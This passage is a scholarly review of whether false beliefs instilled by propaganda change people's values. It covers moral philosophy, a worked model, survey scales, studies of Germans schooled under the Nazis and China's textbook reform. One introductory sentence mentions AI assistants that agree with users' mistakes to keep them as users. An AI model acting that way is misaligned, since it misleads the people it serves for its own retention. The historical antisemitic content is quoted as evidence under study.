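# Can entrenched false factual beliefs lead to lasting value change?

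## What would count as a change of values, and how a false belief could cause one

Moral and political positions depend partly on what people believe to be true and partly on what they care about. Someone who favours a curfew may care little for liberty, or may care about it a great deal but believe that a riot is coming. People who live for years with a distorted picture of the facts, supplied by a school, a radio station, a party or a circle of friends, often end up with very different positions from those they would otherwise have held. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have studied this in children who grew up under dictatorships, in audiences of propaganda and in members of extremist movements. It is much harder to tell whether these people acquired different values or kept their old values and applied them to false beliefs.

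The difference matters mostly because accurate information should in principle reverse a change in conclusions alone, but may do nothing to reverse a change in values. The same issue comes up in artificial intelligence research on assistants that agree with their users' mistakes to keep them as users, and on futures in which one set of values stays in control for a very long time.

### Facts, values and what follows from both

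A factual belief is a view of how the world is, which evidence could show to be false. A value is something a person considers good, right or important, together with how much weight they give it against other things. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025) make the same distinction between "is" and "ought" statements in *Motivated political reasoning*, though they also found in a US experiment that thinking about values can shift factual beliefs.

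An attitude is a stance for or against something, such as a policy, a leader or a group. Most political attitudes are derived, meaning that they follow from values together with factual beliefs. Pattanaik (2019) makes this point about welfare economics. If people in one society are healthier, freer and better educated than people in another, it follows that the first society is better only if we also assume that health, freedom and education are good, a premise so obvious that people seldom state it. Likewise, a concern for public safety supports no particular policy without a claim about where the danger lies, so a new belief about the danger can reverse someone's attitude to a policy even if their values stay the same.

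Some claims are hard to classify as either factual claims or value judgements. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, imagines polling economists on whether certain statements are value judgements. Nearly all would say yes to "the more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" and no to a statement comparing two measured levels of inequality. They would split over the claim that people with less than five dollars a day live in poverty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) goes further in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, arguing that words such as "courageous" and "barbarous" both describe and judge, and that nobody can separate the description from the judgement. Propaganda is full of such words. A child who learns that certain neighbours are parasites has picked up both a claim about what they do and a verdict on them. Still,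 plenty of the claims that matter are plainly factual, such as the claim that the neighbours poisoned the well.

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1967) called a person's value judgement "basic" if they would keep it however their beliefs about the facts changed, and "non-basic" otherwise. Suppose someone holds that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If they would withdraw that judgement in a case where the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer, it is non-basic. Or suppose someone thinks that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than output. When challenged on the economics, they may fall back on the principle that the government should do nothing to cause inflation. That principle may also rest on factual assumptions, and the questioning can continue until, perhaps, it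 reaches a judgement that no fact would change.

Sen was arguing against the view, common at the time, that people who disagree about ends have nothing to discuss. The economist Lionel Robbins had given the morality of taking interest as an example of a disagreement that leaves no room for argument. Sen replied that nobody can tell in advance whether such a disagreement is basic. Asking the person does not settle it, because no one has thought through every possible state of the facts. Hypothetical cases can show only that a judgement is non-basic. Putnam quotes Sen as saying that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". This is a problem for studying false beliefs, because one successful correction shows that an attitude depended on the facts, but even a hundred failed corrections leave open whether it depends on a fact nobody has yet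 found.

Read literally, Sen's definition may seem to rule out a false belief changing someone's basic values. If a false belief led someone to give up a judgement, they revised it because their factual assumptions changed, so it was never basic. Separating reasons from causes avoids this problem. A false belief can give a person a reason to revise a judgement, and learning the truth then removes that reason. The belief can also start a process, such as a habit, a career or a way of looking at certain people, that reshapes what they care about without serving as a reason for the change. Learning the truth need not reverse that process. A lasting change of values, as meant here, is a new judgement or a new weight that would remain after the person learned the facts.

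People can stop pursuing something without ceasing to value it. In *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, Nussbaum and Sen (1987) distinguish "object failure" from "value rejection". New technology may leave no room for free, unroutined work, so that people who prize spontaneity can no longer have it (object failure), or it may lead people to stop prizing spontaneity (value rejection). The two can look identical to an observer, since in both cases people stop pursuing the thing. A false belief can easily produce object failure. Someone convinced that free elections always end in civil war may stop asking for elections but still wish that they worked. Nussbaum and Sen add that the two processes are related, since people often stop valuing what they can't have. They also hold that a rejection based on reasoned criticism and new knowledge deserves respect, so a rejection based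 on a falsehood lacks that claim to respect.

### The correction test

Suppose a person is deciding whether to support restrictions on a minority group. They believe with probability *p* that the group will otherwise cause a serious harm, which the restrictions would prevent. They give this harm a weight of 10 and the group's rights a weight of 3, so they support the restrictions when *p* × 10 is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 0.3.

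| Situation | *p* the person really holds | *p* × 10 | Weight on rights | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the propaganda | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | Opposes |
| After the propaganda | 0.6 | 6 | 3 | Supports |
| Corrected, values intact | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 | Opposes |
| Corrected, concern for rights gone | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Supports |
| Claims to accept 0.05 but does not | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | Supports |
| Corrected, concern for rights eroded | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | Opposes |

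Propaganda that raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.6 turns an opponent into a supporter without changing their values. The correction test is to try to bring *p* back to 0.05 by correcting the false belief, and see whether the person returns to opposition. If they do, their support was a derived attitude. If they don't, either the weight they place on the group's rights has fallen below 0.5, which would be a change of values, or they still hold the false belief with a probability above 0.3 and aren't reporting it.

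The arithmetic also exposes some limits. Support at *p* = 0.05 would equally follow if the weight on rights had stayed at 3 and the weight on the harm had risen from 10 to more than 60, because a choice like this reveals only the ratio between the two. That would still be a change of values, but a different one. The last row of the table is more troubling. Here the weight on rights has dropped by two thirds, yet the person goes back to opposing the restrictions, and the test registers nothing. The damage would appear only at the next scare. It used to take a *p* above 0.3 to win this person over, and now anything above 0.1 will do. To find that out, a researcher would have to vary the threat step by step and note where the person switches. (The model also assumes that people trade rights against safety at all. Some refuse, and psychologists call the values they protect in this way sacred.)

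The test is hard to run on real people. The researcher has to know that the person believed the correction, and respondents soon learn which answer the new authorities want. Mongin notes that an actor who speaks Hamlet's lines makes the same statement as Hamlet but does not make Hamlet's judgement, because he does not sincerely assert it. A former subject of a dictatorship who fills in a questionnaire may also be reciting, and may have been reciting under the dictatorship too. False beliefs also come in bundles. Along with an inflated *p*, the person may have learned that the group stages its grievances and pays the newspapers that print the correction. If only *p* is corrected, the other false beliefs can still support the attitude.

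The problem gets worse with time. After ten years of restrictions, the group may have real reasons for hostility, so the true *p* is no longer 0.05 and the original facts no longer hold. People who grew up with the false belief have no earlier attitude to return to, so researchers have to compare them with other generations or regions. Large corrections also tend to coincide with a lost war or a change of government, which changes what people think those around them approve of. An attitude that returns at such a time may do so because of that perceived norm rather than the facts.

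### Intact values and grave wrongs

False beliefs can greatly affect moral conduct by themselves, according to the philosopher Allen Buchanan. He has urged his colleagues to take up what he calls social moral epistemology, the study of how social institutions and practices form the beliefs on which moral conduct depends. Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, complains that practical ethics spends nearly all its effort on identifying sound principles and neglects the "subversion of morality" by false factual beliefs. People must rely on others for most of what they know, so those who control the supply of beliefs can exploit people's moral powers. A devoted father who becomes convinced that the family next door carries a deadly disease may help drive that family out, even if his devotion to his children is uncorrupted.

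Buchanan (2021), in *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving it Is Not Enough*, extends the argument to ordinary politics. People who overestimate how much progress toward justice their society has made will see little left to do, while those who underestimate how much progress is possible will see no point in trying. He argues that both errors help perpetuate injustice, even among people who firmly grasp the correct principles, are committed to them and have the political influence to act.

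This counts against value change, because Buchanan describes the values as sound and only their application as wrong, which is the second row of the table. His argument still shows that the size of a wrong is weak evidence of whether the values of those who took part had changed, since people with ordinary values can support something monstrous if they believe a sufficiently false *p*.

The political philosopher Rainer Forst doubts that the split is so clean. In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, Forst (2021) argues that knowing what justice means is partly knowing what it demands in practice, so a person who sees a disadvantaged group without seeing the disadvantage has a superficial understanding of justice and a weak commitment to it. Such people may think of themselves as egalitarians but misunderstand equality, believing for instance that it is enough to hold a right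 on paper. Forst also disputes Buchanan's example of pessimists who think humans are too selfish for social justice. Because any conception of justice includes a view of human nature, he argues, these pessimists hold a different, thinner conception of justice rather than an egalitarian ideal they have regretfully set aside.

Forst offers this partly as a hunch, and it seems much stronger for some cases than for others. He assumes that anyone who is not deluded can clearly see the injustice. Where that is so, years of not noticing do suggest something about what a person cares to notice. The inference fails where a censor has hidden the evidence. The correction test can help there, because someone who is appalled on first seeing the evidence already had a perfectly good grasp of justice. Forst also predicts in passing that a false belief will, given time, change a value, and this matters more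 for the present question than his main argument does. If people believe that certain injustices are unavoidable, he says, they will stop caring about them and "may someday no longer call them injustices".

### How a belief might reach a value

Psychologists and philosophers have described several processes that could make a change last even after the person learns the truth. These processes affect different numbers in the worked example.

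The oldest account is from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, so that the remaining tie is "historical, not functional". A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for it years later, as a wealthy banker. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor keeps hoarding after the need has gone. One of Allport's laboratory cases comes close to testing whether a motive survives correction of the belief behind it. An experimenter put collodion, a sticky fluid, on rats' ears, and the rats scratched and cleaned to remove it. A month after the experiment began, their ears showed no irritation under the microscope, but they still made far more cleaning movements than untreated rats. Allport notes that the experiment does not show whether the habit was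 permanent. In humans, he points to phobias that persist after patients have learned exactly how they began.

The person in the example first backed the restrictions as a means to safety. After years of vigilance, they may come to value the vigilance itself, or the order and purity that the restrictions were supposed to protect. That would add a new term to the sum. If enforcement itself is now worth 2.6 to them, they support it at *p* = 0.05 because 0.5 + 2.6 exceeds 3, even though they care about the group's rights no less than before.

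Allport's critics asked why, if means turn into ends, people do not develop a passion for walking or getting dressed. He conceded the point and limited the principle to pursuits that are never finished, such as art, science, religion or love, because a skill loses its drive once it is perfected. Guarding a nation against a hidden enemy would seem to qualify because the work never ends, while stamping identity papers would not. But Allport's evidence consists of everyday examples, animal studies and experiments on habits and interests. None of it concerns moral weights or false beliefs, so applying the principle to them is conjecture.

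A different process directly reduces the weight people give to the group's rights, by excluding its members from the people to whom moral rules apply. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the general phenomenon moral disengagement. People ordinarily hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and Bandura listed ways they avoid this self-condemnation, including using euphemisms, shifting responsibility to superiors, blaming the victims and treating them as less than human. In an experiment that Bandura, Underwood and Fromson published in 1975, students who overheard a group described as animalistic gave its members what they believed were stronger electric shocks than did students who had heard a favourable description. In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Kteily, Bruneau, Waytz and Cotterill had people place groups on the familiar drawing of an ape turning into an upright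 human. People who placed a group lower tended to support treating it more harshly, even after the researchers controlled for dislike of the group.

It is not obvious that this is a change of values. In Bandura's theory, people keep their moral standards but suspend them selectively, which suggests that they could also restore them. "They do not suffer as we do" is a factual belief. If the exclusion depends on that belief, it is another derived attitude, and correcting the belief should lead people to include the group again. There is also evidence that much violence does not require dehumanization. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that dehumanization increased people's willingness to harm others for gain, but not their willingness to harm those they thought deserved it. Someone who believes a group is guilty still treats its members as responsible human beings. Exclusion becomes a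 change of values when it persists after people have given up every belief that once justified it, and the studies just described did not test for that.

A false belief can also change values through habit and identity. Allport observed that people often become what they at first pretend to be, such as the professional hostess who grows fond of a role that once irked her, or the prisoner who comes to love his shackles. In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a mechanism for a similar effect, in which people learn their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. Someone who has marched, saluted and informed for ten years therefore has strong evidence of being a believer. By then the person has also gained friends, a career and a marriage through the false belief, and giving it up means admitting that the ten years were a mistake. This may well be the most common reason that attitudes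 outlast corrections, and it is the easiest to mistake for a change of values. A man who stays in a movement because his friends are there may value friendship exactly as he always did. If he moves to another town, he may drift away from the cause, which a man whose values had changed would not do so readily.

The remaining process is the only one that works through reasoning. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and adjust each until they fit. If the case judgements rest on false facts, people will adjust their principles to fit the falsehoods. For example, a woman believes that nobody should suffer for what a relative did, but then repeatedly hears false reports of families who hid murderers. She judges that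 those families deserved punishment, finds that her principle forbids it, and weakens the principle to allow collective penalties in an emergency.

A perfectly careful reasoner would undo this change on learning the truth. She would drop the case judgements that rested on the false reports, and would then have no reason to weaken the principle. By Sen's definition, the weakened principle was therefore non-basic. So the change lasts only if the reasoner loses track of why she made it, which people usually do, because they remember their principles far better than the cases that led to them. She may also have used the weaker principle to judge other matters, and those judgements now seem to confirm it. There may also be more than one stable arrangement of principles and judgements, so a reasoner who starts from her changed views and corrects the facts might not return to her original values.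 Rawls tried to guard against some of this by admitting only judgements that people make calmly and without fear, but propaganda is designed to undermine those conditions.

### What the survey scales can tell apart

Researchers who look for such changes in large populations mostly use four questionnaires. These questionnaires differ in how well they separate values from factual beliefs, which affects how strongly a change in scores suggests a change in values.

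The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scales come closest to measuring the weights in the worked example. In 1992 Schwartz distinguished ten broad values, including security, conformity, tradition, power, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone). Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, or say how much they resemble a person who holds it. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating so that the scores show relative priorities. The questions depend little on the state of the world. But a respondent's security score can jump either because they have come to value security more or because they think an attack is near and a priority they already had has become urgent.

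The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, covers five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as whether someone suffered are when they decide what is right or wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. One is that it can never be right to kill a human being, which is nearly the same judgement Sen used as his example of a basic value. The questionnaire mostly doesn't measure which people respondents think deserve moral concern. Someone who has stopped caring about an entire people can give the same answers on care and fairness as before while thinking only of everyone else, and the Schwartz scales have the same limitation.

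Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), a scale the psychologist Bob Altemeyer introduced in 1981, measures how much weight people give to obedience, convention and punishing those who break with them. Many of its items combine a value with a factual claim about the state of society. For example, respondents who agree that the country needs a mighty leader to destroy the radical new ways that are ruining it must also believe that something is ruining it. Propaganda about national collapse could therefore raise people's RWA scores without changing how much they value obedience.

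The social dominance orientation (SDO) scale, which Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues published in 1994, measures the preference for some groups ranking above others. It has a milder form of the same problem. Some items state only a preference, such as whether group equality should be an ideal. Others contain a prediction, such as that there would be fewer problems if certain groups stayed in their place. Bad information alone can lead a respondent to accept the prediction. A shift on the items about ideals is therefore better evidence of a changed value than a shift in the total score. For either scale, it helps a great deal if the researchers also separately measured what respondents believed about the groups and dangers in question.

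## German children schooled under the Nazis

From 1933 to 1945 the Nazi government taught German children falsehoods about who Jews were and what they had done. The Allies then occupied the country, rewrote the school curriculum, took control of the newspapers and made many Germans watch films of the concentration camps. Half a century later, survey interviewers asked people who had grown up under the Nazis what they believed about Jews and how they felt Jews should be treated. Their answers show how long the effects of this teaching lasted and give limited evidence of whether it changed anything besides beliefs.

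### What the children learned

Teachers told pupils that Jews were inferior to "Aryans" and evil by character, and they brought the subject into mathematics as well as biology. In *Taught to hate*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015) quote an exercise that gives Germany's 1933 population as 66,060,000, including 499,682 Jews, and asks for the percentage of "aliens", which is less than 0.8 per cent. They also reproduce a photograph of two Jewish pupils looking down in front of their classmates while the teacher points to a handwritten warning that the Jew is "our greatest enemy". Some teachers had children search church records for families that had recently converted from Judaism, and officials later used the results to draw up deportation lists.

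The Hitler Youth continued these lessons outside school. Children entered its junior branch at ten, and by 1936 membership was compulsory for all "Aryans". The official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology, according to the working paper *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012).

Some of this teaching consisted of factual claims, such as that Jews were biologically inferior, or that an international Jewish conspiracy had started the war and was behind the bombing of German cities. Children were also taught moral claims, such as that the purity of the race was worth protecting and that Jews had no claim to equal treatment, a principle the government had already put into law. Much of the teaching combined the two. The arithmetic exercise could have used accurate numbers and still taught a moral lesson, because the word "aliens", like Putnam's examples, both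 describes and judges.

### What they told interviewers in 1996 and 2006

The German General Social Survey (ALLBUS) interviews a representative sample of residents every two years. In 1996 and 2006 it included seven questions about Jews. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) analysed the answers of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, leaving out anyone whose parents or grandparents were not German. Voigtländer and Voth arranged the 1-to-7 answer scale so that 7 was always the most anti-Semitic answer. The table groups the questions by the kind of judgement they call for and gives the share of all respondents who answered 5 or higher.

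| Question | Kind of judgement | Answered 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Do Jews have too much influence in the world? | Mostly factual | 27% |
| Do Jews exploit their status as victims for their own advantage? | Factual, with an accusation | 46% |
| Are Jews partly responsible for their own persecution? | Factual, with blame | 17% |
| Should Jews have equal rights? | Evaluative | 22% |
| How would you feel about a Jew marrying into your family? | Evaluative | 26% |
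| How would you feel about a Jewish neighbour? | Evaluative | 12% |
| Are you ashamed of German crimes against Jews? | Evaluative | 13% |

Voigtländer and Voth averaged each person's answers to all seven questions to get a score for broad anti-Semitism. They also counted people as "committed" anti-Semites if they answered 6 or 7 to each of the first three questions.

About 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s met that definition. After adjustment for education, sex, views of the economy and some features of the town, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, which puts their rate between 9% and 10%. Their broad score was 0.35 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, higher than the average of 3.15 among everyone else. Part of the gap exists because younger Germans are less anti-Semitic in general. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s cohort only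 with other people born before 1950, the differences shrank to 3.9 percentage points and 0.20 points.

Germans born in the 1920s spent more of their youth under the Nazis, so one would expect them to be at least as anti-Semitic. Both men and women in this group had higher broad scores than average, but only the women were more often committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical men died in the war, because many of them volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had particularly high casualties. They found that the sample included fewer men of that age from places with a record of attacks on synagogues, deportations and anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. This pattern is suggestive but is not direct evidence of what the dead men believed, and Voigtländer and Voth call their explanation only likely.

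The results for the youngest are more puzzling. A child born in 1939 was six when the regime fell, and roughly half of the 1930s cohort never reached the minimum age for the Hitler Youth. Voigtländer and Voth point to studies in which preschool children already favour their own group, and to the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth and recalled that five- and six-year-olds swallowed nationalist instruction "as naturally as our morning milk". The size of the 1930s peak also seems to depend on how birth years are grouped. In their 2012 paper, Voigtländer and Voth centred each group on the start of a decade and found that about 7% were committed anti-Semites in each of the three groups born from 1915 to 1944. The last of those groups had little or no Nazi schooling. Voigtländer and Voth doubt that Nazi indoctrination directly affected its youngest members and suggest that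 parents passed the ideas on.

### Where the teaching took hold

Parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran for the German national parliament from the 1890s. They never won much of the national vote, but they took more than 40% in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth compared the average vote for these parties between 1890 and 1912 with survey answers from the same places about a century later. Nearly 8% of respondents were committed anti-Semites in the third of districts where the parties had done best, compared with slightly more than 2% in the third where they had done worst.

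Past votes for anti-Semitic parties predicted the attitudes of the 1930s cohort much more strongly than those of other people. The economists estimated that an extra ten percentage points for these parties was associated with a share of committed anti-Semites 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only 0.4 points higher among other respondents. They put the gap between this cohort and everyone else at about 4.3 points in a town with no anti-Semitic votes and 8.3 points in a town where the parties had won a tenth of the vote. By contrast, in towns where the Communists and Social Democrats had been strongest in the 1920s, the 2012 paper found no significant difference in broad anti-Semitism between people born in 1920–39 and others.

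Voigtländer and Voth attribute this pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs. But a six-year-old has few beliefs about Jews, so the adults around the child probably mattered more. Heck wrote that his generation never had a chance "unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide". Parents who voiced disagreement with radio broadcasts may have given a child reason to doubt the teacher, while those who agreed with the broadcasts made the false belief harder to dislodge.

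Voigtländer and Voth think Nazi propaganda influenced children mainly through schools and youth organizations. They argue by elimination. They found no relationship between anti-Semitism in the Nazi-era cohorts and a city's radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members per head, whereas schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere. But that reach also leaves no unexposed group for comparison, and the number of radio subscribers is a rough guide to what children heard.

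The comparisons between towns may also be less secure than the comparisons between cohorts. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) re-examined two other studies that Voigtländer and Voth worked on, both of which trace support for the Nazis to much earlier local history. One linked medieval pogroms to Nazi votes in 1928. Guinnane and Hoffman found that this link rested on outliers, many of them in Bavaria, and that it shrank to about a fifth of its size under a method less sensitive to outliers. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a better explanation. They did not test the schooling study, but regional differences could explain its interaction with old votes more easily than its differences between birth cohorts. Bavaria stands out in the ALLBUS answers too, with 48% of people in Lower Bavaria rejecting equal rights for Jews,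 against 10% in Hamburg. The schooling study's main estimates adjust for the local share of Protestants but not for region, apart from the former Soviet zone.

### Other explanations for the gap between cohorts

People born in the 1930s were between 57 and 76 when they answered the questions, and older people may simply be more prejudiced. In *Antisemitism in East and West Germany*, Bergmann, Heyder and colleagues pooled surveys from three decades and tried to separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, which is difficult because any two of these determine the third. They found that agreement with anti-Semitic statements declined until people were in their mid-fifties and rose afterwards. Older generations were also more anti-Semitic even after accounting for age. However, the study put everyone born between 1887 and 1938 into one generation, which mixes children of the Nazi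 period with people who were adults before it began.

The 2015 comparisons between cohorts do not adjust for age, but some in the 2012 paper do. After that adjustment, people born in 1920–39 still scored about 0.35 points higher than others on the broad measure in a town with average support for the left. When Voigtländer and Voth also adjusted for hostility to foreigners in general and for right-wing politics, the cohort scored only 0.13 to 0.16 points above Germans born after 1959, and no more than 0.1 above those born in 1940–59. This may be too strict, since Nazi teachers also preached contempt for other groups, and the adjustment removes any effect of that teaching on attitudes towards them. Still, it leaves little difference specific to attitudes towards Jews. Ageing alone does not explain the pattern, because people born before 1920 did not have unusually high scores, although the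 survey included too few of them for a precise estimate.

The same children also lived through bombing, hunger and the loss of fathers, and such hardship might embitter anyone. Voigtländer and Voth found no relationship between anti-Semitism and the amount of rubble or the share of destroyed flats in a city, even among people born in 1920–39. This is only weak evidence against bombing as the cause, because ALLBUS recorded where people lived when surveyed, and more than ten million Germans had fled westward after the war. It also does not address other ways the period affected children. *Learning to Participate in Politics* (2017), for example, uses regional differences in the expulsion of Jews to study how childhood events affect adult political behaviour.

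Selective survival probably hides part of the effect. If the keenest young Nazis died at the front, the surviving men of the 1920s cohort would look milder than the cohort did when it left school. Boys born in the 1930s were mostly too young to fight, so this explanation hardly applies to them.

Differences in candour could work in the other direction. Public anti-Semitism became taboo after 1945, and people who grew up with the taboo may hide views that their elders state openly. Bergmann and colleagues found that respondents were less likely to agree with anti-Semitic statements when speaking to an interviewer than when filling in the questionnaire alone, which suggests that some people conceal their views. If candour increased steadily with age, the oldest respondents should have given the most anti-Semitic answers, and they did not. But people learn what they may say partly from those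 around them in early adulthood, and someone born in 1935 came of age in the 1950s, when surveys classed about a third of Germans as anti-Semitic.

### Did their values change?

The 5.8 percentage point figure measures beliefs. To count as committed, a person had to agree strongly with the first three statements in the table, none of which is about how Jews should be treated. Voigtländer and Voth report that the cohort was also more inclined to deny Jews equal rights and to object to Jewish neighbours and in-laws. But their tables contain only combined scores for each cohort, so it is unclear how much of the 0.35 difference came from these evaluative answers. If it had come from the first three questions alone, the score on each would have had to be about 0.8 points higher.

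Among respondents as a whole, beliefs and evaluations were only loosely connected. In the 2012 paper, the first three questions correlated with one another at 0.46 to 0.52, and the questions about rights, neighbours and in-laws at 0.44 to 0.65. Correlations between the two sets of questions were much lower, from 0.23 to 0.33. The question about shame was only weakly related to any of the others. Thinking that Jews have too much influence therefore only weakly predicted whether someone would deny them equal rights. The questionnaire may explain part of the separation, because ALLBUS also asked the questions about rights, neighbours and in-laws about other minorities, and some people will have given the same answer for every group.

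Committed anti-Semites had an average broad score of 5.3. They had answered 6 or 7 to the first three questions, so their average on the other four must have been between about 4 and 5, which is neutral to mildly hostile, compared with around 3.2 for all respondents. People with extreme beliefs therefore had worse attitudes to how Jews should be treated, but their attitudes were much less extreme than their beliefs. This is roughly what we would expect if many of them still had some commitment to equal treatment, or if they knew that rejecting equal treatment sounds worse than complaining about Jewish influence.

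Evaluative attitudes can also persist. *Married to Intolerance* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) examined the question about a Jewish in-law separately. About half of respondents were neutral, but 39% in Lower Bavaria found the idea quite or very disagreeable, compared with 5.6% in Hamburg. People were more welcoming in places that had voted less for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Similarly, in the 2012 paper, opposition to equal rights was 0.32 points higher in the third of towns with the strongest anti-Semitic and Nazi voting than in the third with the weakest, while the difference in beliefs about influence was 0.20. Towns with different voting histories thus differed at least as much in what people thought Jews were owed as in what they believed about them. But these comparisons are between places, and Nazi schooling may not have had the same effect.

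One of the beliefs, that Jews exploit the memory of the Holocaust, must have been acquired after the war, because Nazi schools could not have taught it. Bergmann and colleagues call this secondary anti-Semitism and connect it with the wish for a national identity free of guilt. People whose parents and teachers had served the regime had an obvious motive to believe it. This suggests that the children kept something more general than a set of false claims, and that it helped them acquire new ones. It could have been loyalty to their families or hostility, which would be closer to a value. It could also have been an older false factual belief about Jewish greed, from which the new claim follows easily.

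The correction test is inconclusive here because many people never accepted the correction. The Allies could force Germans to attend films about the camps, but not to watch them. In Bavaria in 1951, 94% of judges and prosecutors were former Nazis, so the adults with authority over a teenager had often served the old regime. The Allies' methods may also have mattered. Voigtländer and Voth found that broad anti-Semitism was about a third of a point lower in the former British zone than in the American zone. They suggest that Germans thought the British policy of concentrating on senior Nazis was fairer than the American policy of investigating much of the population. Bavaria was in the American zone, which could account for some of the difference, but a difference of similar size appeared in two of their three comparisons of towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the zones.

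Because the false beliefs survived, a refusal to grant equal rights could still derive from them. A better test would compare only respondents who reject all three belief statements, to see whether those born in the 1930s are still more opposed to equal rights or a Jewish in-law than those born earlier or later. Voigtländer and Voth do not report this comparison, but it requires only the individual answers, which ALLBUS releases without town names. If the difference persisted, it would be evidence of a change in values, provided that respondents were honest and held no other false beliefs that the survey missed.

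Even then, false beliefs might not have caused the change. A child who watches a teacher humiliate two classmates can learn contempt without accepting any claim about biology or world politics, and a five-year-old is unlikely to work out whom to despise from factual claims. Children may have learned the dislike first and used the claims to justify it later. Comparing birth cohorts cannot separate these possibilities, because the same teachers taught the same children the false claims and the hatred together.

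## Textbook reform in China and East German attitudes after reunification

Because Nazi schooling reached children everywhere, researchers have no unexposed group to compare them with. China replaced its politics textbooks gradually in the 2000s, so researchers can compare students who used the new textbooks with students who did not. But the Chinese government is still in power, so researchers cannot use the reform to study what happens to taught attitudes after the teaching stops. They can study this in East Germany, where the communist government fell in 1989, a year before reunification with West Germany.

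### How the textbook reform worked

Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks for pupils entering senior high school, the three years before university. All provinces except Shanghai used the same old books and later the same new ones, but they switched in different years. Pupils who had already started senior high school kept the old books and took a university entrance exam based on them, so two pupils a year apart in the same school could learn quite different politics.

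In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this staggered timing to measure the textbooks' effect. In spring 2013 they emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities, to invite them to take a survey. Nearly 2,000 students from 29 provinces completed it, a response rate of 18.6%. These students had started high school between 2006 and 2009, and about two-thirds had used the new books.

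The method is called difference-in-differences. Beijing switched textbooks in 2007 and Sichuan in 2010. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average trust in officials on a five-point scale is 3.2 among Beijing students who started high school in 2006 and 3.5 among those who started in 2007. Both groups are from Beijing, so permanent features of the city, such as its wealth, can't explain the difference. But the younger group might be more trusting all over China, perhaps because they have spent less time at a liberal university. In Sichuan both groups used the old books, so a difference between them can't come from the new ones. If trust is 0.1 higher in Sichuan's younger group, the method subtracts that from Beijing's 0.3 and attributes the remaining 0.2 to the textbook. Cantoni and colleagues did the equivalent for all the provinces at once.

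The estimate would still be wrong if something else had affected each province's students in the same year their textbook changed. Richer provinces tended to switch earlier, but the main results stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for this, for school spending and for changes of provincial leader. Successive groups who used the old books gave much the same answers, and answers jumped with the first group to use the new ones. Trust in banks, charities, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting.

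### What changed and what did not

The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the students' answers varied. Positive numbers mean students moved toward the views the government wanted, or behaviour consistent with those views.

| Topic | Effect of the new textbooks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, courts, army and police | 0.25 | Yes |
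| How democratic China is | 0.21 | Yes |
| Scepticism about free markets | 0.19 | Yes |
| Honesty of officials and rarity of bribes | 0.16 | Yes |
| Doubts about unrestricted democracy | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a world citizen | 0.07 | No |
| Unity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 | No |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | No |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | 0.21 | Yes |
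| Voting and joining political groups | 0.08 | No |

These effects are modest. Cantoni and colleagues estimated what share of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government came to agree with it. The median share across all the questions was 8%, although the share was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. The evidence is also a little weaker than it appears in the table. When the researchers allowed for students from the same province resembling one another, the *p*-values for the first four rows rose to between 0.03 and 0.07. When they let each province follow its own trend, the effect on views of Chinese democracy was no longer significant, but the effect on national identity became significant. The null result on identity is therefore less secure than the results on trust and bribery.

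Students' answers on the environment moved away from the views the government wanted, though possibly by chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as competing with economic growth, which the government also wanted. The new books contained little about the subject, and 93% of students were already willing to pay more for environmental protection, which left little room for an increase. Neither explanation works for national identity. The term for the Chinese nation as a single people appears once in the old books and 100 times in the new ones, but students' sense of being Chinese hardly changed.

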